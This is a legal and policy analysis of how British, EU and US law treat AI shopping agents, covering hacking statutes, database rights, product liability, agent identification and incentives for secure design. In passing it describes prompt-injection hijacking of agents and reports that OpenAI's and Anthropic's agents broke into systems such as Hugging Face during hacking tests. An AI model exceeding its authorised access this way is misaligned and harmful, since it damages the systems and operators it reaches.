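Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data. The access must be unauthorized, and the person must know it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person got in or caused any damage or loss. The maximum sentence is two years. In 2005 a London court fined Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, £400 under this section. He had donated to a tsunami appeal, suspected that its website was fraudulent, and tested it by typing extra characters into its address.

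The computer that performs the function can be different from the one that holds the data. When a provider's server tells the user's browser to click, and the click makes the store's server send a page, the provider has arguably caused a computer to perform a function. Under section 17, a person likewise secures access to data if they alter, copy, use or display it by causing a computer to perform a function. Perplexity won its appeal by showing that its servers did not contact Amazon's, which would matter much less under this wording.

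The user's request doesn't rule out the provider as a cause, because two people can cause the same event. Nor does it matter that the provider didn't know which store the user would choose, because the intent need not be directed at any particular computer or data. In Scotland the section also covers a person who intends "to enable any such access to be secured", which describes a provider well.

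### Who may consent

Under section 17(5), access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is, so consent from one entitled person is enough. If customers are entitled to control access to their own order history, their permission protects the provider despite the store's letter. If only the store is entitled, the customer's permission has no effect, even before the store objects. *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit's Facebook case, matches neither outcome, because users' permission counted there until Facebook objected.

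The leading British case favors the store. An American Express employee in Florida could open any customer's account on her computer, but her employer allowed her to open only the accounts assigned to her. She opened others and passed the details to a man who used them to take money from cash machines. In 1999, in an extradition case known as *Allison*, the House of Lords held that her access to the other accounts was unauthorized. The judges took the right to control access to mean the right to permit or forbid it. A store normally has that right, since it decides who may use its accounts and how.

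*Allison* is hard to reconcile with *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court's decision about the police sergeant. The employee's login opened every account, so under *Van Buren* the access was probably authorised. Lord Hobhouse added that permission to view data may not include permission to copy it. A store that did not object to the customer seeing a page could still use this against Comet, which sends captures of the page to Perplexity's server.

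Knowledge is the harder element to prove. A shopper who has never read the terms doesn't know that the store bans agents. A provider that has received a letter knows that the store objects, but its managers could say they honestly believed the customer's consent was enough. No British court appears to have decided whether such a belief would be a defense for an agent provider.

The Act can also apply across borders. Sections 4 and 5 require only that either the accused or the computer holding the data was in the relevant part of the UK. The Act therefore covers a shopper in Leeds who uses a store's server in Virginia, but probably not an American provider in the same transaction, because those sections don't mention the location of the browser between the shopper and the server.

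### Damage and tools

Section 3 covers unauthorized acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or who is reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Only someone with responsibility for the computer can consent to the act, so the customer cannot. Ordering paper impairs nothing, so the section has little relevance to an ordinary shopping agent. It is highly relevant to an attacker who hijacks agents and makes them post fake reviews, because it also covers "causing an act to be done", even if the attacker never contacts the store's computers.

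A provider might worry more about section 3A, which makes it an offense to supply a program believing it is likely to be used to commit or assist a section 1 offense. The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the provider accessed any computer itself. But users commit a section 1 offense only if they know their access is unauthorized, and most shoppers don't. A pop-up like the one Amazon showed Muse's users would make that knowledge easier to prove.

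The Act is poorly suited to cases where an agent breaks into a system on its own. Mishcon de Reya doubts that OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face intrusion would be a section 1 offense, since nobody seems to have intended unauthorized access. The firm thinks the law may not cover companies that recklessly or negligently release a dangerous system. Section 3 doesn't fill that gap, because it covers recklessness about damage only when the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorized.

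The Act creates only criminal offences, so a store can't use it to claim damages or an injunction, and Amazon could not have brought its American lawsuit under it. A company can bring a private prosecution in England, but it would have to prove the provider's knowledge beyond reasonable doubt.

### The slow reform of the British statute

The debate about changing the Computer Misuse Act is mostly about security researchers, who have no special defense if they test a system without permission. On December 3, 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities, according to *Latest News* by the CyberUp Campaign, which represents the firms that want the change. In May 2026 the government included reform of the Act in its planned National Security Bill. The campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment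 to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this "a genuine turning point".

According to The Record, industry groups complained that some British firms already move sensitive research to countries with clearer laws. One researcher admitted to a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network, and the officer told the researcher not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest.

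Parliament does not appear to have passed the reform yet. A defense for researchers wouldn't help a shopping agent, and it would not settle whether a customer can consent to an agent's visit. A separate government amendment of October 19 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would come later.

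### What EU hacking law requires

The EU's anti-hacking law is a directive, which tells member states what their own laws must achieve. Article 3, *Illegal access to information systems*, requires them to punish intentional access "without right" gained "by infringing a security measure", except in minor cases. Member states may also punish access that doesn't meet these conditions, so whether it is a crime depends on the country.

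*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) also addresses the question the Supreme Court left open in its *Van Buren* footnote. According to recital 17, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that breach is the only reason the access was unauthorized. Recitals guide the interpretation of a directive and are not binding by themselves, but this one is much clearer on this point than anything in the CFAA.

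In Germany, unauthorized access to data is a crime only if the offender overcomes a protection against it. An agent working in a browser where the customer has already signed in doesn't overcome the login, so the store's ban alone probably wouldn't make the visit a crime. The store would have a better case if the provider had changed its software to get past a block, as Amazon says Perplexity did. German courts don't require the protection to be strong. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a company's database with a password he had found in readable form in the company's software.

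French law punishes anyone who fraudulently enters or stays in a computer system, even if the system has no security measure. Olivier Laurelli, a blogger, used Google to find documents that a French health agency had left open by mistake, and downloaded thousands of them. He carried on after noticing a login page elsewhere on the site, and in 2015 France's highest criminal court upheld his conviction for staying in the system. An agent provider that keeps working inside customers' accounts after receiving a store's letter faces more legal risk in France than in Germany, though it could still argue that it acted openly and with the customer's permission.

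*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires member states to make it a crime to seriously hinder a system by, for example, entering or deleting data. This covers an attacker who uses hijacked agents to flood an online store, but only if the attacker meant to hinder the store's system.

### Ryanair's terms and the database right

Ryanair has fought travel sites as persistently in Europe as in Delaware. PR Aviation, a Dutch company, let people compare budget flights and charged a commission on bookings. It took the data from Ryanair's website, where every visitor had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes.

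The EU's 1996 Database Directive gives lawful users of a protected database some rights that a contract can't remove. PR Aviation relied on these rights in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that they exist only if the directive protects the database. Otherwise the owner can restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. As a result, the owner of an unprotected database can be freer to write restrictive terms than the owner of a protected one.

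National courts still have to find that a contract exists and is valid, so the case does not prove that website terms bind scrapers in Europe, although people sometimes cite it as proof. PR Aviation had itself ticked the box accepting the site's terms, whereas the provider of a local agent has not, so a European store has the same trouble as Amazon in showing that the provider agreed to anything.

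A store that can't prove a contract may still have the database right, which lasts 15 years and belongs to anyone who invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data. The owner can forbid others to take or reuse a substantial part of the database. Investment in *creating* data doesn't count, so a store has a weaker claim to its own price list than a marketplace has to the listings it gathers from other sellers.

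An agent making one purchase uses only a few entries from a store's database, so it doesn't infringe the database right. A provider that searches stores for millions of users might. In *Innoweb v. Wegener* (2013), a Dutch search engine passed its users' queries to a car-sales site in real time, about 100,000 a day. Each user saw only a few advertisements, but the Court of Justice held that the search engine was reusing a substantial part of the database. An agent provider could answer that its product isn't a dedicated search engine for one kind of listing. It could also cite *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), in which the court held that a use infringes only if it puts the owner's ability to recover its investment at risk. An agent may not create that risk if it brings the site paying customers, but it might if it makes shoppers skip the advertisements.

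### Terms that consumers can ignore

EU law also protects consumers from unfair standard terms. A term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The UK has kept a similar rule since leaving the EU. Neither rule protects companies such as PR Aviation or Perplexity.

A court would probably uphold a plain ban on agents, since a store can cite concerns about fraud and security. A clause that makes customers pay for everything a hijacked agent does, however careful they were, seems more likely to be found unfair, as does a large fixed penalty. In a 2016 case about Amazon's German-language site, the Court of Justice held that a clause choosing Luxembourg law was unfair if it misled consumers into thinking they had lost the protection of their own country's law.

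Whether a ban is fair can affect the provider indirectly. In England, as in California, a store could sue the provider for inducing customers to break their contracts. Since *OBG v. Allan* (2007), the store has to show that the provider knew of the breach and intended it, either as an end in itself or as a means to another end. If the terms ban agents, sending one to the site is itself the breach, so a provider that has read the terms would struggle to argue that the breach was only a side effect. But an unfair ban doesn't bind the customer, so the provider would not be inducing a breach.

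| Question about a local agent | Ninth Circuit | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the site? | The user | The user, and possibly the provider | Depends on national law |
| Is the customer's consent enough? | Not for someone who enters after the store sends a letter | Unsettled, but *Allison* favors the store | Unsettled; a "right holder" in part of a system can consent |
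| Can breaking the terms alone be a crime? | Probably not | Possibly, if the person knows the access is unauthorized | It should not be, according to recital 17 |
| Can the store sue under the hacking law? | Yes, with a $5,000 loss | No | Not under the directive |
| Is there a database right? | No | Yes | Yes |

Bank accounts are an exception, because payment law in both places gives licensed services a right of access with the customer's consent.

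### A product liability law for people, not stores

European law gives more help to some victims of a hijacked agent than American law does. Member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive from December 9, 2026. EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

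A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements. A provider can be liable for failing to supply a security update while it still controls the software. It also can't reduce its liability to the victim by blaming the attacker who exploited the flaw, an argument that would be central to an American negligence case. The provider can't limit this liability in its terms either, so a cap like OpenAI's $100 would have no effect on such a claim.

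A court could hold that users can't expect complete safety from prompt injection. Many countries also let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product was released. This defense seems useless here because developers have known about prompt injection for years, and the defense doesn't cover known flaws that nobody could fix.

But only a natural person has a right to compensation. The European Parliament lists the covered harms as death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data "not used for professional purposes". Money lost in a bad purchase isn't on the list. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point while noting that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from AI agents. The rule gives odd results:

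- If a hijacked agent deletes its user's family photos, the user can claim.
- If it buys a $900 printer, the user can't claim the price under the directive.
- If it fills a store with fake reviews, the company that runs the store has no claim.
- If it wipes the database of a hobby forum that one person runs for fun, that person probably does.

A sole trader is a natural person, but the data in their web shop is professional, so they are no better off than a company.

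### Who has passed the new rules

With four days left, many countries look likely to miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

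CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive because of its special trade arrangements with the EU. The rest of the UK keeps its 1987 statute, under which it is unclear whether software alone is a product.

The delay matters because a directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties until a country puts it into national law. An Austrian whose agent deletes their photos in January may have to rely on the old law, or sue the state for being late. The new rules also apply only to products released after December 8. An agent already on the market probably stays under the old rules until an update changes it substantially.

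### The liability law that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims prove fault under national law by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and by presuming in some cases that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The victims could have included companies, such as a store attacked by hijacked agents.

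The Hugging Face intrusion revived the idea of AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October, and that one of them wants it to cover testing as well as finished products. The center-right considers the EU's AI Act sufficient. The Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

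A store therefore depends on each country's ordinary fault rules, which differ widely. England has an economic loss rule like California's, and German law is mostly similar, although some German courts treat erased data as damaged property. France has no such general bar. A French store that spent €80,000 removing fake reviews could recover the money from a careless provider if the store proved that the carelessness caused the expense. This makes France the best of these places for such a store to sue.

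### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, applies directly in every member state. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU and lists browsers among the "important" products that need closer checks. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must design products securely, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

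The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. A hijacking through prompt injection seems to count as such an attack, although regulators may not want a report every time a planted sentence misleads a model. Countries are still setting up enforcement. A German parliamentary committee approved Germany's bill on October 14, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

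The regulation covers a browser like Comet and the provider's servers that it needs to function. It probably doesn't cover an agent that people use only through a website, because online services that aren't part of a product are outside its scope. In the Ninth Circuit, by contrast, the provider of a cloud-hosted agent faces the greater legal risk.

After an attack, the manufacturer must also tell the affected users of its product, but it has no similar duty to the stores that the hijacked agents visited.

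## Whether these rules reward or punish secure agent design

A provider pays to make its agent harder to hijack, but much of the benefit goes to stores and forums that pay it nothing. The law could correct this by making providers pay for the harm their agents do to websites, but it mostly doesn't, and some of its rules favor designs that are less secure or harder for a site to recognize. The effect is clearest in four decisions: whether the agent identifies itself, where its browser runs, how closely the provider supervises it, and whether the provider tests it on live sites.

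### Identifying the agent

An agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Smith noted in the Comet ruling that an accurate user-agent string would let Amazon block the agent. Perplexity sent Chrome's string instead, kept its access to the store, and won the appeal.

Identifying an agent honestly lowers its provider's legal risk somewhat, since a disguise can help a website operator prove interference with contract or circumvention of a bot check. But the operator has to prove several other things to win those claims, and often can't. A provider that identifies its agent therefore risks losing access it needs in exchange for a modest reduction in legal risk.

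A user-agent string is also poor proof of identity, because an impostor can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing requests, addresses this. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the agent's provider signs its requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on its own domain. The site uses the public key to check the signature. Someone who copies the agent's name but lacks the private key can't produce a valid signature.

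Adoption of request signing is still patchy. OpenAI's cloud-hosted ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security firm DataDome began seeing signatures from Muse around October 12, about three weeks after Amazon started blocking it. Meta made no announcement, and at the end of October few of Muse's requests carried a signature. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed PACT, a Cloudflare protocol for deciding which agents to trust, in June.

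A store can use a signature to identify the company that sent a request, but not to determine whether the agent is secure or which customer it is working for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats the inability to identify the customer as a central problem. If one of an agent's 100,000 customers commits fraud, a store that can identify only the agent may block all of them. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) describes a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. This would make it less risky for providers to identify their agents honestly, though operators could use the identifier to track people if it stayed the same across sites. A coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, which sets many internet standards, but Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed.

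Signing suits cloud-hosted agents better than local ones because a key can stay secret on the provider's server, whereas anyone can try to extract a key that ships inside a browser. A local agent could ask the provider's server to sign each request, but that would involve the server in every request to the store. The store could cite this as evidence that the provider controls the visit.

### How merchants treat agents that identify themselves

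The merchant benchmark by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues gives some idea of what agents lose by identifying themselves honestly. On September 30, 2026, its simple bot and automated browser together sent about five requests to each of the 555 merchant sites from one location in Ontario. Both gave their name and a link to their operator, and neither solved a CAPTCHA or tried again under another name.

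| What the program met at the home page | Simple bot, share of sites | Automated browser, share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| A page it could read | 75.3% | 76.2% |
| A challenge, a block or an error message | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| A page with almost no text | 4.3% | 0% |
| No answer from the site | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| A robots.txt rule against the visit | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Most merchants therefore let an honest agent read at least the front page. The 105 sites that neither program could read include some that timed out, and 76 sites (13.7%) challenged or refused both programs. One company's bot-management service accounted for 61 of the 119 sites that turned away at least one program. A change to that company's default settings could affect honest agents faster than a court ruling could.

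The researchers also had an agent evaluate a purchase at four large merchants. When programs that identified themselves tried to read the offers, an airline, a resort and a hotel refused them. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three sites.

We would expect this result if sites penalized programs for declaring themselves, but it doesn't prove that they do. The browser sessions differed in other ways, and the researchers deliberately sent no undeclared program for comparison, so the sites might have refused any automated visitor. The programs also carried no signature, and a signed agent might do better.

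Access to a site doesn't guarantee that an agent can follow its user's instructions. In a separate check of 330 merchants, automatic rules could determine the full price from the published pages at only 18. The rules usually failed because the pages did not make the tax clear. An audit found that the rules often missed terms that the pages did state, so the true number is probably higher. Still, an agent with a $100 limit often can't tell before checkout whether a product is within it.

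### Running the agent locally or in the cloud

In the Ninth Circuit, a provider has a strong legal reason to run its agent locally, because the court then treats the user as the one who enters the site. A provider that runs its agent in the cloud after receiving a cease-and-desist letter probably enters the site without authorization.

Neither local agents nor cloud-hosted browsers are always more secure. A local agent may share a browser with the user's email, bank and work accounts, so an attacker who hijacks it can reach all of them. A cloud-hosted browser can start empty, hold the login for only one store and be deleted when the task ends, and the provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once. But the provider's servers then hold login cookies for many people, which makes them an attractive target.

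A provider that cared only about security might have its agent read unfamiliar websites in a disposable cloud browser and buy from known stores in the customer's own browser. The access ruling gives providers a reason to use the customer's browser for every task that involves an account. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives them a reason to use a cloud browser instead, because it imposes security duties on browsers but probably not on agents that people use only through a website.

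### Monitoring and overriding the agent

Smith left open whether a provider could control its agent so closely that the provider itself enters the site. Suppose a provider screens every page for planted instructions, cancels orders above the user's limit, and lets an employee take over if an agent appears to have been hijacked. These controls would make the agent safer for the store, but the store could also cite them in a lawsuit as evidence that the provider runs the visits.

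Courts could avoid this by treating a provider that stops an action differently from one that starts it. A provider that cancels a $900 order doesn't enter the store's website any more than a bank does when it declines a card. An employee of the provider who takes over the session and clicks through the customer's account comes much closer to entering it. Until a court makes this distinction, a cautious lawyer might advise against offering the takeover feature, even though it could stop an attack in progress.

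Monitoring also creates evidence of what the provider knew. A provider whose staff watch an agent post spam and let it continue is usually in a worse legal position than one that never monitored the agent.

Safeguards are good evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, and they can help a provider fight an injunction. Smith wrote that Perplexity's "asserted cyber improvements" at least partly counteracted Amazon's evidence of security risks, although the court had not tested those improvements. A provider that fixes flaws promptly may therefore be able to keep its product on the market during a lawsuit, which could be worth far more than avoiding damages.

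### Testing on live sites

A provider has to send its agent to a real store's site to find out whether text planted on the pages can hijack the agent. Opening public pages is probably lawful under *hiQ*, but testing inside accounts is riskier. If the store has told the provider to stay out, an employee who runs the test on a company machine can't argue that a customer made the visit.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy offers limited reassurance. It directs federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith testing for security flaws if the researcher tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve the security of the kind of system accessed or protect its users. A provider that sends an agent to a store is mostly looking for flaws in the agent, so the policy may not apply. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and the department can change it.

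Private companies have acted against researchers. According to EFF, Facebook shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation and demanded that they take down published work. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly over scraping for a report that criticized the platform. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but the center still had to defend itself.

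The amount of research that never happens is hard to measure. In a 2016 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. The survey predates both *Van Buren* and the 2022 policy, so researchers may worry less now. The Comet ruling should help researchers whose software runs in volunteers' browsers. Jake Karr of the Knight First Amendment Institute called it a win for "independent journalism and research".

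Some deterrence is useful, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests show. Even in a modest experiment, a test instruction planted in a real store's reviews might hijack a stranger's agent. Providers can avoid this by testing on copies of web pages or by asking the store for permission. But a copy may lack the live advertisements and bot checks that agents meet in practice, and a store that bans agents is unlikely to help improve them.

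### A $2 million defense

Suppose a provider can spend $2 million a year on a defense against hijacking that would cut the expected harm to other companies' websites from $5 million to $1 million. The defense is worth buying from society's point of view because it prevents $4 million of expected harm for $2 million.

Whether the defense saves the provider money depends on how much of the harm the provider has to pay for. If it pays for 25%, the defense saves it $1 million and costs $2 million. The provider breaks even at 50%, so one that pays for less than half the harm has no financial reason to buy the defense.

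The provider's share of a site's losses depends on the chance that the site identifies the provider, wins and collects, and on how much of the loss the court awards. If sites succeed one time in three and recover half their losses when they do, the provider bears about 17% of the total. For a local agent in California, the share may be close to zero, because the CFAA bars claims over negligent design and the economic loss rule blocks most negligence claims.

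Suppose the defense also requires the agent to identify itself, for example so that stores can report attacks to the provider. The agent earns $10 million a year from work on other companies' sites, and blocking costs it 19% of that, or $1.9 million. The 19% is the share of home pages that neither program in the merchant benchmark could read, so it is only a rough guide to lost revenue.

| Share of harm the provider bears | Liability it avoids | Net gain from the defense | Net gain after blocking |
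|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −$2 million | −$3.9 million |
| 25% | $1 million | −$1 million | −$2.9 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $0 | −$1.9 million |
| 75% | $3 million | +$1 million | −$0.9 million |
| 100% | $4 million | +$2 million | +$0.1 million |

With blocking, the defense pays for itself only if the provider bears more than 97.5% of the harm. If blocking cost the provider more than $2 million, the defense would not pay for itself even under full liability.

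The revenue an honest provider loses may go to a rival whose agent hides its identity, so it isn't necessarily a loss to society. But if the rival has no defense against hijacking, some of the harm moves with the customers, and blocking honest agents could leave the stores no safer.

### What reputation, insurance, blocking and contracts can add

The model leaves out several reasons a provider might buy the defense anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI spend money on defenses against prompt injection, although no court has ordered them to compensate anyone for a hijacking.

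Reputation probably explains much of this. A hijacked agent can steal its own user's money or read their email, and customers leave a product that does that. If the $2 million defense also saved the provider $1.5 million in lost business, the provider would need to bear only an eighth of the harm to websites to break even, or 60% after blocking. The incentive is weaker for attacks that don't harm the user, such as posting fake reviews, because the user may never learn of them.

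Liability insurance adds less incentive to build secure agents, because it covers what a provider legally owes. If the provider is unlikely to owe a store anything, its insurer has little reason to demand better security against this kind of harm. The store can insure itself, but if its insurer pays the claim and then sues the provider, the insurer's case is generally as weak as the store's. Some insurers may not cover the risk at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

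Blocking would give providers a strong incentive to build secure agents if stores blocked only insecure ones. But stores usually know much more about an agent's identity than about its security, and an agent that hides its identity may avoid the block. In *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), Cloudflare offers site owners tools to charge automated visitors instead of blocking them. A fee would be a smaller penalty for an honest agent than losing access, but a flat fee would not reward security either. Cloudflare sells these services, so it benefits from convincing site owners that they have a problem.

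A contract can deal with security directly. A store could admit an agent if the provider signs the agent's requests, passes security tests and agrees to pay for hijackings. Large stores and large providers can negotiate such terms, and commerce protocols could include standard versions. But if the stores with contracts suffer only 30% of the preventable harm, the provider saves only $1.2 million, which is less than the defense costs. The owner of a small shop or a hobby forum is unlikely to negotiate with OpenAI or Meta. A store that sells its own shopping agent may also prefer to keep rivals out, however secure they are.

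Together, these incentives may be enough for a well-known provider that depends on its customers' trust, but they are much weaker for an unknown provider that disguises its agent.

### Requiring agents to identify themselves

The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), which Representative Laurel Lee introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would make some ways of disguising bots illegal. A draft dated July 17 covers AI agents and would require bots to send an accurate user-agent string and disclose their purpose. It would ban deploying or directing an unidentified bot in a way likely to burden a site's "technical or commercial operation", and would separately ban intentionally making a bot look human for use with a generative AI service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could seek up to $53,000 per violation. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee.

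Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string would be a serious problem under this bill. Read literally, the bill could also cover an ordinary shopper, because asking a bot to buy something "directs" it. An agent that ignores advertisements might burden a store's commercial operation without slowing its servers.

New York's legislature has passed a narrower bill that protects news sites. The New York State Senate text would require a crawler to identify its software and the company behind it, and to disclose every possible use of the content. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* reports that the bill covers AI agents and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Despite that headline, the bill still needs approval from Governor Kathy Hochul, who does not appear to have signed or vetoed it yet. The law firm Clark Hill expects changes before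 any signature.

Some civil-liberties groups and technology companies oppose the bill. EFF and 17 other organizations object that publishers could obtain subpoenas to identify a visitor without showing that the visitor did anything wrong. EFF gives the example of The Markup, a news site whose crawlers posed as Firefox browsers to see Amazon's search results as shoppers saw them. The Internet Archive (2026) argues that the problem is excessive scraping, not anonymity, and that a law about news sites does nothing for Wikipedia. The *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026) from NetChoice, a technology trade group, warns that the bill would also cover cybersecurity scanning.

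These objections are strongest for software that reads public pages. They are weaker for an agent that logs in and buys things, because the store already knows the customer. A duty that applied only to agents acting inside accounts would not affect most anonymous research.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would also remove the advantage that disguised agents have over honest ones. But it would make all agents easy to block, which would most benefit site operators that want to exclude them for commercial reasons. Pattison and colleagues would therefore also require platforms to disclose how they treat agents and to restrict them only as far as a concrete risk requires. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent could show that it was authorized without naming its user. They also suggest that the FTC could already treat some secret blocking as a deceptive practice.

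The argument that protecting advertising revenue may not be a legitimate reason to block an agent is less convincing. It treats agents as comparable to ad blockers, but a free news site would have to serve visitors that earn it nothing, which is a lot to ask.

### Strict liability and safe harbors

Under strict liability, the provider would pay for a hijacking even if it had been careful. If sites could recover all their losses, the provider in the model would save $4 million with the defense, so it would buy it.

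A working negligence rule could also lead the provider to spend the $2 million, because a court would probably find it careless not to spend that much to prevent $4 million of harm. Under strict liability, though, the court doesn't have to judge an agent's security, and such judgments are difficult and soon outdated. Strict liability also makes the provider pay for the remaining $1 million of harm, which might persuade it not to offer its riskiest features. But lawmakers would have to make an exception to the economic loss rule, or a store whose site was filled with fake reviews would still recover almost nothing.

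Strict liability could also encourage providers to disguise their agents, since a store can't sue a provider it can't identify. If providers had to cover all losses, stores would have less reason to remove planted instructions from their pages. Reducing compensation for careless stores would help preserve that incentive.

A safe harbor would protect providers that identify and secure their agents, perhaps by shielding them from hacking claims and capping what they owe if an agent is hijacked. This would appeal to a provider that runs its agent in the cloud and has received a cease-and-desist letter. It would offer little to a provider whose agent runs on the user's device and who already bears almost none of the harm. A safe harbor therefore works best alongside greater liability for providers that don't qualify.

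The most useful part of a statute might be a small provision under which screening pages, keeping logs and stopping a hijacked agent do not count as accessing the site. Providers could then supervise their agents without giving site operators a new argument against them. The statute could also protect tests that a provider announces in advance and runs slowly in its own accounts.

Defining "secure" is the hard part. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can keep rewriting them, so a safe harbor based only on known attack texts would protect agents that a persistent attacker could easily hijack.

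### Borrowing the rules of open banking

Banks and financial apps had a similar dispute. Customers gave apps their banking passwords, and the apps logged in and read the pages, often against the bank's wishes. European law now lets licensed or registered services access payment accounts with the customer's consent, and the bank can't require a contract with the service. The service must identify itself to the bank and carry liability insurance or a similar guarantee.

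In the United States, section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in 2024 that would have let authorized apps collect the data for them. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. The bureau also reopened the question of who may act as a consumer's "representative", which matters for AI agents too.

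The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, would give users a similar right on large online platforms. It would let them appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and change settings for them.

| Question | EU payment rules | The 2024 US rule | Warner's June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the customer open? | Payment accounts, to view them or pay | Financial data | Accounts on platforms with more than 50 million US customers |
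| What must the service do? | Obtain a license or registration and identify itself | Obtain signed authorization and meet security and privacy rules | Register with the FTC, protect user data and keep records |
| When can the operator refuse? | If it has evidence of unauthorized or fraudulent access | For reasonable security concerns | If the provider is unregistered, the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or it fails reasonable security standards |
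| Who pays for an unauthorized payment? | The bank refunds the customer, and the payment service reimburses the bank if it was responsible | The rule doesn't say | The draft's duties don't say |

The European rules fit the model well. The service doesn't lose access by identifying itself, and it pays for losses it causes. If it bears nearly all the harm and loses nothing to blocking, the $2 million defense is a good investment. But banks are large regulated companies that can build special channels for outside services, and most websites aren't. Licensing would also be a heavy burden for a small agent provider.

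Warner's draft avoids the first difficulty by covering only the largest platforms, and it makes access depend partly on security. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds would have to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC, and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem and a right to appeal. Providers would then lose revenue for insecure agents, rather than for honest ones as they can today. The draft would also let platforms charge reasonable fees for heavy use. This could matter because Pattison and colleagues say platforms have told them that one request to an agent may produce 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor.

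The draft protects users better than it protects websites. An agent must act with care and put its user's interests first, and the provider can't remove these duties in its terms. A certificate from an approved body creates a presumption that the agent complies. But the duties don't include compensating a store for fake reviews, so the provider would still have too little reason to prevent harm that its users never notice. An agent could lose access to a large platform because of repeated attacks, but the rules on access don't cover a small shop.

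*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, by Tech Policy Press, describes independent agents as a possible "computational counterweight to platform domination". Warner's draft bill serves that purpose better than any other. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that he cited the attack. About 700 agents carried it out, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Those agents weren't working for any customer, so registering customers' agents would probably not have stopped them.
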